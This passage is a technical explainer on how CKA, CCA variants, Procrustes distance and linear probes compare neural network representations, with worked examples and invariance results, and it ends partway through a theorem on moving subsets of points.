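# How reliable are CKA and other measures of similarity between neural networks?

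## What it means to compare the representations of two networks

Measures of representational similarity are formulas that compare the internal activity of two artificial neural networks and return a single number for how similar it is. The user typically has two trained networks, or one network before and after further training, and has run both on the same inputs. The outputs are easy to compare, for example by checking whether both networks call a picture a cat. The internal activity is harder to compare because it consists of thousands or millions of unlabeled numbers for each picture. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines 53 measures, some of which use only outputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), SVCCA and Procrustes distance are three of the best-known measures that use internal activity. Model stitching compares networks by experiment,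 joining the early layers of one to the late layers of another.

Researchers use these scores to compare architectures, for instance to see whether two image-recognition designs process pictures in similar ways, or what happens inside a network when it gets wider or deeper. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who proposed CKA for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, also asked whether one architecture trained twice from different random starting weights develops similar representations, and how much these depend on the training data. A second use is tracking training. Raghu and colleagues, who introduced SVCCA in 2017, compared snapshots of a network during training with the finished network, layer by layer, to see which layers reached their final representations first. A third use is measuring how much a model changes during fine-tuning, which is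 further training on a narrower task. More recently, researchers have applied the scores to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that compares such models across vision, language and speech.

In all of these uses, researchers take the score as evidence for a broader claim, either that two networks work in the same way or that one network has changed. The difficulty is in justifying the inference from the score to that claim.

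### Activations as a matrix

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron typically computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights. The whole network is a composition of functions, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$, with one function per layer.

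When a network receives $n$ inputs, the activations of a layer with $p$ neurons form a table with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, called the activation matrix. Row $i$ holds the whole layer's response to input $i$, and column $j$ holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. Here, "representation" means this matrix, and "comparison inputs" means the inputs that produce it. (Some layers, such as those of convolutional networks, produce a grid of numbers per input, which researchers can flatten into a single row.) The two networks being compared must receive the same inputs in the same order, so that the rows of their matrices correspond. The columns need not correspond, and the matrices may have different numbers of them.

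A layer of two neurons and four inputs is enough to show most of what matters.

| Input | Raw activations | Centered | Centered, then rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3 | 2, 1 | 2.12, −0.71 |
| B | 5, 1 | 2, −1 | 0.71, −2.12 |
| C | 1, 3 | −2, 1 | −0.71, 2.12 |
| D | 1, 1 | −2, −1 | −2.12, 0.71 |

Centering means subtracting each column's average from its entries, here 3 for the first neuron and 2 for the second. Adding the same constant to a neuron's response on every input does not help distinguish the inputs, and the next layer can cancel the constant with its offset. Most indices therefore start from centered columns.

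The four centered points form a rectangle, wide along the first neuron and narrow along the second. Principal components are the directions of activation space ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Here the first principal component runs along neuron 1 and accounts for 80% of the variance, and the second runs along neuron 2 and accounts for the other 20%. In a real layer, each component usually mixes many neurons. Distances between inputs depend mainly on the large components, but the small ones can still matter. If the network's task were to separate A and C from B and D, the second component would contain all the information it needed.

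### Why neurons do not match up

Two networks can't be compared by correlating the first neuron in a layer of one with the first neuron in a layer of the other, and so on, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that reordering a layer's neurons, and their outgoing weights to match, gives an equivalent network. Swapping the two columns in the example leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the correlation between neurons in the same position is then exactly zero. When two networks start training from different random weights, nothing makes the same feature appear in the same position in both.

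Pairing the neurons of two networks one-to-one can leave some without a good match. Li and colleagues trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts, correlated every neuron in one copy with every neuron in the same layer of another over a large set of photographs, and searched for the best pairs. Many neurons had a near-perfect counterpart, but others had none. In the first layer, the best available correlation fell to about 0.3 for the worst-matched neurons. One explanation they offer is that two networks may devote different numbers of neurons to the same thing. If one network covers human faces with six neurons and the other with five, a one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with an unrelated partner, even though both groups might cover the same set of distinctions.

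The last column of the table shows this difficulty most clearly. Rotating the rectangle by 45 degrees leaves every distance between inputs unchanged, so A is still closer to B than to C. But the correlation between old and new neuron 1 is only 0.89, and between old and new neuron 2 only 0.45. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would report a difference even though the arrangement of the inputs is identical.

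A similarity index is any rule that turns two representations into one number. It needs invariances, which are changes to a representation that don't affect the score. Klabunde and colleagues list the kinds of change that researchers most often want an index to ignore. These differ in how much of the representation's geometry they preserve.

| Change to the representation | Distances between inputs | Angles between rows |
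|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | Same | Same |
| Rotation or reflection | Same | Same |
| Multiplying everything by one positive constant | All scale by that constant | Same |
| Adding a constant to each neuron | Same | Generally differ |
| Any invertible linear map (including uneven stretching) | Generally differ | Generally differ |
| An affine map (a linear map plus constants) | Generally differ | Generally differ |

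Researchers disagree about how far down this table an index should go. Raghu and colleagues argued for invariance to every invertible linear map, because the next layer could undo it. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations $X$ by weights $W$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the product unchanged, since $XAA^{-1}W = XW$. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) similarly treats two groups of neurons as having learned essentially the same representation if an affine map carries one onto the other.

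Kornblith and colleagues disagree because of how networks are trained. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and in the linear case it converges first along those with the most variance. They also observe that networks trained from different starts tend to share their large principal components, so the relative size of the components seems to carry information. An index that is invariant to any invertible linear map ignores that information. It gives two networks that agree only in their largest components the same score as two that agree only in their smallest. They recommend an index that is invariant only to rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling.

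If we multiply the second neuron's activations by four in the example, the next layer can compensate by dividing its weight by four, but A's nearest neighbor becomes C instead of B. Whether this counts as the same representation depends on what the comparison is for. The rescaling doesn't affect what a later layer could extract, but it considerably changes how the inputs lie relative to one another. In some settings, even representations that differ only by a rotation shouldn't be treated as the same. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations whose axes have a meaning, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark". A rotation would destroy the alignment between axes and meanings, which someone may want to compare.

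### Geometry and behavior

Everything so far concerns representational similarity, which is similarity in the geometry of activations, regardless of how the network uses them. Functional similarity is similarity in outputs, or in what later layers can do with the activations. The simplest functional measure for classifiers is disagreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give different answers. Comparing accuracy is cruder, because two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of inputs might disagree on no inputs or on as many as 20%.

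Similar behavior and similar representations can each occur without the other. For example, two networks can behave identically but have different representations if one is a copy of the other with extra neurons in a hidden layer, given arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) uses this construction among others. Later layers receive nothing from the new neurons, so the output is exactly the same for every input. However, the activation matrix has new columns, and their values can be large enough to dominate the leading principal components. Rotating the enlarged matrix won't remove this added activity.

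The reverse case is even easier to build. If we copy a network and swap the weights for "cat" and "dog" in the copy's final layer, all the hidden layers remain identical, so any sensible index gives each of them a perfect score. But the copy now labels as "dog" every cat that the original classified correctly. Braun and colleagues write that a change in function can occur "entirely in downstream layers".

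Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But similar outputs don't imply similar representations in the intermediate layers.

Artificial constructions like swapping the cat and dog weights show what is possible, but it takes experiments to find out how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

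### Linear probes

We can also ask what information a later stage could read from a layer, a question that falls between geometry and behavior. The standard tool for this is the linear probe. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) freeze a trained network and train a separate linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, on the activations $h$ of one layer. Softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities. Because this training changes only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the network as it was, they compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

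A linear probe tests whether information is present in a form that a very simple classifier can use. Testing only whether the information is present would be uninteresting, because no layer contains more information about the input than the input itself. The property need not be the one the network was trained to predict. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding vulnerabilities in code with language models, describes placing a probe after each layer to predict the number of lines in a piece of code.

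Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that a successful probe shows that a property is available in the activations but not that the network uses it, because the probe and the network are trained separately. A high accuracy also needs a baseline, since probes can extract a surprising amount from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe can memorize its training examples. One control that Belinkov describes is to train the same probe on randomized labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels.

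Probes also behave differently from an index that measures distances. If we stretch a layer's activations with any invertible linear map, a newly trained probe can adjust its weights to compensate and do just as well, unless its training penalizes large weights. Two layers can therefore support equally good probes even if they arrange the inputs quite differently.

### What a reliable score would require

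A similarity score should meet five requirements before anyone bases a conclusion on it. First, it should ignore differences that do not matter. The clearest example is the order of the neurons, and the dispute over linear maps is about which other differences the score should ignore.

A similarity index should also detect the differences that matter. This requirement is in tension with the first, because an index cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by a change it is invariant to. For example, an index that returned 1 for every pair would ignore all irrelevant differences but also miss every relevant one. Which differences matter depends on the claim being made. If the claim is about behavior, the relevant differences are those that alter outputs or what later layers can do.

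A comparison also needs a known score for unrelated networks. One way to get this null score is to shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that each input's activations in one network are paired with a different input's activations in the other, and compute the index again. If unrelated representations of the same size already score 0.6, then 0.7 is weak evidence of similarity. The scale can also be misleading. Several indices are cosines or build on them, and Klabunde and colleagues point out that a cosine of 0.95, which suggests near-identical representations, corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees.

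A similarity score should be stable under the choice of comparison inputs. Each activation matrix depends on both the network and the inputs, so some variation is legitimate. Two classifiers may represent easy pictures similarly and unusual ones differently, for example. But if replacing a handful of ordinary inputs with other ordinary inputs changes whether the networks count as similar, the result reflects those particular inputs rather than how the networks generally compare on ordinary inputs.

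The last requirement is resistance to manipulation. Klabunde and colleagues mention that similarity measures could help settle whether one party has reused another's model, a legal setting in which someone has a motive to push the score up or down. The requirement also matters without an adversary, because if a score can change a lot while the network's outputs stay fixed, ordinary training might change it by accident. A high or low score is then weaker evidence of how the two networks behave.

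## How CCA, SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance are computed

Each index is computed from two activation matrices with centered columns. $X$ holds the activations of $p_1$ neurons in one network on $n$ inputs, and $Y$ holds those of $p_2$ neurons in the other network on the same inputs. The neurons have no natural pairing, and the indices differ mainly in how they handle this. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) sorts them into those that align one set of activations with the other, such as Procrustes distance, and those that compare the internal structure of each representation, such as CKA. The division isn't sharp, because the paper puts canonical correlation analysis (CCA) in the second group even though CCA also fits a linear map to each network.

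An example with simple numbers makes the indices easier to compare. Suppose two layers have eleven neurons each. In both layers the first neuron has variance 100, the other ten have variance 1, and no two neurons in the same layer correlate. The first neuron responds identically in the two networks. The ten small neurons of one network have nothing to do with those of the other. Suppose also that the supply of inputs is unlimited, so that unrelated neurons have a correlation of exactly zero instead of a small chance value. The covariances are then

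$$\Sigma_X=\Sigma_Y=\mathrm{diag}(100,1,\dots,1),\qquad \Sigma_{XY}=\mathrm{diag}(100,0,\dots,0).$$

The two layers share only one direction out of eleven, but that direction carries 100/110, or 91%, of the variance, so some indices score the layers as similar and others do not.

### Canonical correlation analysis

Harold Hotelling introduced CCA in 1936 to relate two sets of variables. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) applied it to comparing deep networks in *SVCCA*.

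1. Choose one weight per neuron in each network, $w_X$ and $w_Y$, so that the weighted sums $Xw_X$ and $Yw_Y$ correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$.
2. Repeat, requiring each new sum to be uncorrelated with the earlier sums from the same network, until the smaller layer has no directions left.
3. Average the correlations.

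No trial and error is necessary. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out the standard solution. It first whitens each layer, which means rescaling it so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions correlate. It then takes the singular value decomposition of the covariance between the whitened layers:

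$$\Sigma_X^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}=U\Lambda V^\top .$$

A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation. The amounts of stretch are the singular values, and here they are the canonical correlations. Two averages are in common use, with $p_1$ as the width of the smaller layer:

$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i \rho_i,\qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i \rho_i^2 .$$

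In the example, whitening divides the first neuron's activations by 10 and leaves the others alone. The matrix becomes $\mathrm{diag}(1,0,\dots,0)$, so one canonical correlation is 1 and the other ten are 0. Both averages are 1/11, or about 0.09.

CCA is invariant to every invertible linear map because whitening removes all information about scale, and centering makes it invariant to added constants too. This invariance can hide real structure. Kornblith and colleagues applied several indices to Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, whose layers alternate between two kinds of operation. One step in each layer multiplies every channel by its own factor. After that step, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern, in which layers of the same kind resembled each other. CCA could not show this pattern because such a rescaling doesn't change its scores.

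### Discounting the small directions

The plain average weights all canonical correlations equally, including those for directions in which the activations barely vary. Raghu and colleagues found evidence that many directions are unnecessary. In a fully connected layer of 512 neurons, they kept only the 25 directions that their method ranked highest, and the network classified images almost as accurately as before without retraining. A second problem is that whitening magnifies the directions with the least variance the most, so a small disturbance to the activations can change the correlations considerably.

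SVCCA (singular vector CCA) deals with both problems by discarding low-variance directions. It finds the principal components of each layer, keeps enough of the largest ones to account for 99% of the variance, and runs CCA on what remains. The score is the mean canonical correlation.

In the example, the score depends heavily on the threshold. The total variance is 110, so a 99% cut must retain 108.9. That takes the shared direction and nine of the small ones, and the score is 1/10. A 90% cut must retain 99, which the shared direction does alone, and the score is 1. Raghu and colleagues describe the threshold in terms of variance in their main text, but the formula in their appendix adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. By that rule the example's total is 20 instead of 110, and a 90% cut keeps nine directions and gives 0.11, so "SVCCA at 90%" can mean a score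 of either 1 or 0.11 for the same pair of layers.

Raghu and colleagues motivate the first step with a thought experiment. Layer A has 50 directions. Layer B contains those 50 and 150 directions of noise, while layer C contains those 50 and 150 other useful directions. CCA gives A and B the same correlations as A and C. If the noise is small, discarding low-variance directions reduces B to 50 directions but not C. The difference appears only in the number of directions left, because the mean score averages over the smaller layer's 50 directions and is perfect for both pairs.

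Morcos and colleagues kept all the directions and changed the average. They compared a layer at many points in training with its final state, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had leveled off. They took the unsettled directions to be noise. Their index, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), gives each canonical correlation a weight that reflects how much of the original activity its direction accounts for:

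$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\left|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\right| .$$

Here $x_j$ is the column of activations of neuron $j$, and $h_i$ is the $i$-th canonical sum, rescaled to length 1. In artificial data with a known mixture of shared signal and unshared noise, the plain mean fell as the number of noise directions grew. SVCCA was more stable, and PWCCA was the most stable.

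In the example, suppose each canonical direction lines up with one neuron. The inner product of a neuron with its own direction is then proportional to the neuron's standard deviation, so the shared direction gets weight 10 and each of the others gets weight 1. The score is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5.

That supposition matters because the weights are sums of absolute values, which change when a layer is rotated. If we rotate one layer by 45 degrees in the plane of the shared direction and one small direction, keeping the canonical directions fixed, two neurons each carry a part of both. The weight of the shared direction rises from 10 to 14.1, the weight of the small one from 1 to 1.4, and the score from 0.5 to 0.58, although the distances between inputs stay the same. PWCCA is also asymmetric, since the weights come from only one of the two networks. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both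 the inner products and the correlations would remove the dependence on rotation. The result is the share of variance in $X$ that a linear regression on $Y$ can explain, here 100/110.

### Centered kernel alignment

CKA measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two resulting tables of similarities. It therefore doesn't need to match directions between the networks. Computing linear CKA takes three steps.

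1. Center the columns of $X$ and $Y$.
2. Form the kernel matrices $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$. Entry $(i,j)$ is the inner product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$, which is large and positive when the two inputs push the layer in the same direction.
3. Treat each kernel matrix as one long list of numbers and take the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

The four-input rectangle from the previous section shows what this does. The table gives the kernel matrix's row for input A; the matrix's other rows hold the same values in a different order.

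| Pair | Original, or rotated by 45° | Second neuron multiplied by four |
|---|---|---|
| A with A | 5 | 20 |
| A with B | 3 | −12 |
| A with C | −3 | 12 |
| A with D | −5 | −20 |

Rotation leaves the kernel matrix unchanged, so CKA between the original and rotated layers is 1. Stretching the second neuron reverses the signs for B and C. Multiplying the two full matrices entry by entry and adding the results gives 512. Dividing this by the product of the matrices' lengths, 1,088, gives a CKA of 0.47. CCA between the original and stretched layers is still 1.

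The tables have $n^2$ entries, but there is no need to build them. Kornblith and colleagues use the identity

$$\langle \mathrm{vec}(XX^\top),\mathrm{vec}(YY^\top)\rangle=\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)=\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ lays out a matrix as a list and $\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Comparing all pairs of inputs therefore amounts to comparing all pairs of neurons, and

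$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

In the running example the numerator is $100^2=10{,}000$. Each factor in the denominator is $\sqrt{100^2+10\times 1^2}=\sqrt{10{,}010}$, so their product is 10,010. (The number of inputs multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so it cancels.) Linear CKA is therefore 10,000/10,010 = 0.999. It is this high because the shared direction dominates both kernel matrices, which makes the pattern of similarities between inputs almost the same in the two networks. For a typical pair of different inputs, the shared direction contributes around 100 in magnitude to the inner product, while the ten small directions together contribute around 3.

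The inner product is only one choice of kernel, the function that measures similarity between two inputs. CKA in general is a rescaled form of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}.$$

$H$ is the centering matrix. HSIC grows with the scale of either network's activations, so CKA divides the HSIC of the two kernel matrices by the geometric mean of each matrix's HSIC with itself. The simple formula for HSIC is biased when the number of inputs is small. This also biases CKA, and later work corrects it.

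Besides the linear kernel, Kornblith and colleagues tested the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x_i,x_j)=\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. It is close to 1 for inputs with similar activations and falls toward 0 for inputs whose activations are far apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is small, the score depends mainly on which inputs are close neighbors. As $\sigma$ grows, RBF CKA approaches linear CKA, because the exponential becomes nearly linear in the squared distance and centering turns squared distances into inner products. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't change the score. The two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and "CKA" alone usually means the linear version.

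Much of this predates 2019. Cristianini and colleagues in 2002, and Cortes and colleagues in 2012, developed kernel alignment for other purposes in machine learning. Linear CKA is the same quantity as Tucker's congruence coefficient, from 1951, and the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976 for comparing data tables.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, is closely related to CKA. It also makes one table per system over all pairs of inputs, but fills it with dissimilarities. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to choose a measure such as one minus the correlation between two activation patterns, list its values for all pairs in each system, and compute the rank correlation between the two lists. With rank correlation, RSA depends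 only on the order of the pairs from most to least alike, whereas CKA depends on the sizes of the entries. For the rectangle and its stretched version, using ordinary distances, the rank correlation is 0.5, close to CKA's 0.47.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures what is left over. Peter Schönemann solved the underlying problem in 1966. The problem is to find the orthogonal matrix $Q$, a rotation or reflection, that minimizes $\|Y-XQ\|_F^2$. Expanding the square gives

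$$\|Y-XQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XQ).$$

Only the last term depends on $Q$. If $X^\top Y=USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the best choice is $Q=UV^\top$, and the trace then equals the sum of the singular values. This sum is called the nuclear norm and written $\|\cdot\|_*$. The squared distance is therefore

$$d^2(X,Y)=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^\top Y\|_* .$$

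If the layers have different widths, the narrower one needs extra columns of zeros, or a principal component step must bring both to a common width. The raw distance also grows with the size of the activations. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, therefore divide each centered matrix by its Frobenius norm first, after which the squared distance lies between 0 and 2. (They store neurons as rows, and for that layout the product inside their printed formula should be $AB^\top$ instead of $A^\top B$.)

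In the example, the squared distance before normalization is 110 + 110 − 2 × 100 = 20 per input. After normalization it is 2 − 2 × 100/110 = 0.182. To turn this into a similarity, *Geometric Stability* (2026) divides the squared distance by its maximum of 2 and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 100/110 = 0.909. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* instead divides the unsquared distance by the norm of one representation and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.57 for the same pair. Readers therefore need to know which formula a paper used to interpret its "Procrustes similarity".

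*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to prefer the Procrustes distance itself. It is a metric, which means that it is zero only for representations that a rotation or reflection can superimpose (apart from constant offsets), is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality (the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C). One minus the cosine violates the triangle inequality. If A and B are 20 degrees apart, B and C are 20 degrees apart, and A and C are 40 degrees apart, it is 0.06 for each of the first two pairs, which add up to 0.12, but 0.23 for A and C. The angle itself satisfies the inequality, and in the earlier example it is 25 degrees.

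Williams and colleagues found violations of the triangle inequality in real data when they used one minus the normalized Procrustes similarity. At least one violation occurred for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions and for 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs of artificial networks. These violations matter little when comparing two layers, but they can mislead someone who groups hundreds of networks into clusters, because clustering methods often assume that two networks close to a third are close to each other. On the brain data, switching from this measure to the metric changed the hierarchy of clusters.

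### What each index ignores

Centering makes all of these indices invariant to adding a constant to a neuron's activations. They differ in which other changes to one network leave the score unchanged.

| Index | Rotation or reflection | Uniform rescaling | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| SVCCA | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored only if the same directions survive the cut |
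| PWCCA | Can change the score | Ignored | Can change the score |
| Linear CKA | Ignored | Ignored | Can change the score |
| RBF CKA | Ignored | Ignored if the bandwidth follows the typical distance | Can change the score |
| Procrustes distance, raw | Ignored | Changes the score | Can change the score |
| Procrustes distance, normalized | Ignored | Ignored | Can change the score |

Convolutional layers produce one number per channel at every position in an image, so researchers must decide what counts as a neuron and what counts as an input before applying these formulas. One option is to flatten the grid, so that each combination of position and channel counts as a neuron. Another is to treat every position as a separate input and only the channels as neurons. Morcos and colleagues averaged each channel over all positions when they compared networks trained on real and on shuffled labels.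 If the layer is flattened, a rotation can shuffle positions as well as channels, so two layers with entirely different spatial patterns can count as identical. Williams and colleagues demonstrate this with stacked images of handwritten digits and recommend aligning only the channels.

### How much a direction's variance counts

Writing the indices in terms of principal components explains why the scores in the example run from 0.09 to 0.999. Let $u_X^i$ be the list of positions of all inputs along the $i$-th principal component of $X$, rescaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_X^i$ be that component's variance (multiplied by the number of inputs, a factor that cancels). The inner product $\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle$ is then the correlation between component $i$ of one network and component $j$ of the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that

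$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2,$$

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}} .$$

Both formulas add up squared correlations between components. CCA weights them all equally, while CKA weights each one by the variance of the component in the first network times the variance of its counterpart in the second. If a shared component has similar variance in both networks, its weight is roughly that variance squared, so a component with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much. In the example, the large direction counts 10,000 times as much as each small one.

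Procrustes lies between CCA and CKA in how heavily it weights high-variance components. CKA's numerator is the sum of the squared singular values of $Y^\top X$, while Procrustes uses the sum of the singular values themselves, which counts each shared component in proportion to its variance. Ding and colleagues illustrate the difference with two representations that have the same components in different sizes. The CCA distance between them is zero, however much the sizes differ. The unsquared Procrustes distance is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of singular values. CKA depends on products of squared singular values, so the largest ones dominate it. The stretched rectangle also has the same components as the original in different sizes, and its normalized Procrustes similarity is 0.8, between CCA's 1 and CKA's 0.47.

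If every component has the same variance in both networks and is either fully shared or unrelated, each score is the weight of the shared components divided by the total weight of all components. The table shows these scores for the running example. Its last column shows the reverse case, where the networks share the ten small directions and the large one is unrelated.

| Index | Weight of a direction with variance $v$ | Only the large direction shared | Only the ten small directions shared |
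|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1/11 = 0.09 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| PWCCA | $\sqrt{v}$ (if directions line up with neurons) | 10/20 = 0.50 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| Normalized Procrustes similarity | $v$ | 100/110 = 0.909 | 10/110 = 0.09 |
| Linear CKA | $v^2$ | 10,000/10,010 = 0.999 | 10/10,010 = 0.001 |

The four values are all correct, but they measure different things. Mean CCA gives the share of independent directions that the networks have in common, however much variance each direction has. PWCCA gives a similar share but weights each direction by how strongly the neurons vary along it. The Procrustes score is the share of total variance that coincides after the best rotation. CKA measures how similar the networks are in which inputs they represent as broadly alike, and this depends almost entirely on the directions with the most variance. If all eleven directions had the same variance and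 the networks shared only one of them, all four indices would give 1/11.

The last column is more troubling for anyone who reads CKA as a general measure of similarity, because the score is practically zero even though ten of the eleven directions match perfectly. You can't tell from the activations alone which measure is right for a given purpose, because a later layer can give a large weight to a direction with small variance. Mean CCA gives the better picture in both columns if the network's decisions depend on the ten small directions, while CKA does if those directions are noise.

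Williams and colleagues define a partial whitening between these extremes, with a setting $\alpha$ that runs from 0, which gives CCA, to 1, which gives Procrustes. The running example scores 0.09 with full whitening ($\alpha = 0$), 0.75 halfway, and 0.909 with no whitening ($\alpha = 1$). Williams and colleagues recommend keeping $\alpha$ above 0 in practice, because full whitening is numerically unstable when some directions have almost no variance. Kornblith and colleagues describe a similar family that runs from CCA to linear CKA, but they advise against it for exploratory work because the user would have to choose the setting, which would make the meaning of "similarity" less clear.

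### Why CKA displaced the CCA family

CKA became the usual choice after 2019 partly because Kornblith and colleagues identified a case in which CCA fails. They proved that an index invariant to every invertible linear map can't distinguish between any two representations that have at least as many neurons as inputs, provided that no input's activations are a linear combination of the others'. Under these conditions, some invertible linear map carries either representation exactly onto the other. Such widths are common. Some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images, so CCA would need more inputs than the network trained on. An index invariant only to rotation and rescaling, such as CKA, does not have this limitation.

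Linear CKA also has no variance threshold to choose, unlike SVCCA, and treats the two networks symmetrically, unlike PWCCA. Computing it takes a few matrix products and no decomposition. It preserves information about the relative size of components, which Kornblith and colleagues wanted an index to take into account. In their convolutional networks, CKA was far better than the CCA family at matching each layer to its counterpart in a separately trained copy. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, later found the same result for one image architecture, but only weakly for another.

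These are good reasons to prefer CKA to CCA, but most of them don't favor it over Procrustes distance. Procrustes is also invariant to rotation and, once normalized, to rescaling. It works when neurons outnumber inputs, has no threshold, treats both networks alike, and gives more weight to large components, though unlike CKA it requires a matrix decomposition. The 2019 paper that established CKA did not test it against Procrustes, its closest competitor. Kornblith and colleagues discussed Procrustes only in an appendix and left it out of the layer-matching comparison.

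## What can be proved about when the scores rise and fall

Some questions about reliability can be answered without experiments, because each score's formula determines how the score responds to a given change in any network's activations.

### When a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved a theorem that counts against CCA in wide layers. Suppose an index $s$ is invariant to invertible linear maps. If $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ linearly independent rows and $p\ge n$ columns, then $s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z)$ for every $Z$.

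Adding $p-n$ suitable rows below $X$ gives an invertible square matrix $\tilde X$, and doing the same to $Y$ gives $\tilde Y$. The matrix $A=\tilde X^{-1}\tilde Y$ is then invertible, and $\tilde XA=\tilde Y$. The first $n$ rows are $XA=Y$, so $Y$ is an invertible linear transformation of $X$, and the index must give both the same score.

Suppose we compare layers on three pictures, two of cats and one of a truck. One layer places the cats close together and the truck far away. Another places one cat next to the truck. If both layers have at least three neurons and rank 3, the index can't tell them apart. Shuffling the rows of $X$ doesn't change its rank either, so the null score equals the score for a perfect match. For CCA, both are 1. (Centering makes this happen one neuron earlier, at $p=n-1$, because $n$ centered rows span at most $n-1$ dimensions.)

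PWCCA also gives a score of 1, even though it isn't invariant to every invertible map, because it takes a weighted average of canonical correlations that all equal 1. SVCCA avoids this only if its variance cutoff leaves fewer than $n-1$ directions. Linear probes have a related problem. With as many neurons as training inputs, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, so only its accuracy on new inputs is informative.

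The theorem gives no reason to reject the invariance when inputs outnumber neurons. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that this is often the case in small networks and in the final layers of large ones. They think the invariance may be desirable there.

Measures that ignore even more kinds of change make it even harder to tell representations apart. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, is invariant to every invertible map, linear or not. Kornblith and colleagues note that it therefore has the same value for every pair of layers in a fully invertible network. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines two representations as similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input. Any two layers that give every input its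 own activation pattern then count as similar, however they arrange the inputs. The paper treats this as an ideal case and uses graded measures in practice.

### Moving some of the points

The invariance theorem doesn't apply to CKA, but Davari and colleagues proved a theorem that exposes a different weakness. Start with centered activations $X$. Leave a subset $S$ of the inputs where they are, move all the others a distance $c$ in the direction of a unit vector $v$, and call the result $X_c$. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the moved version approaches a limit:

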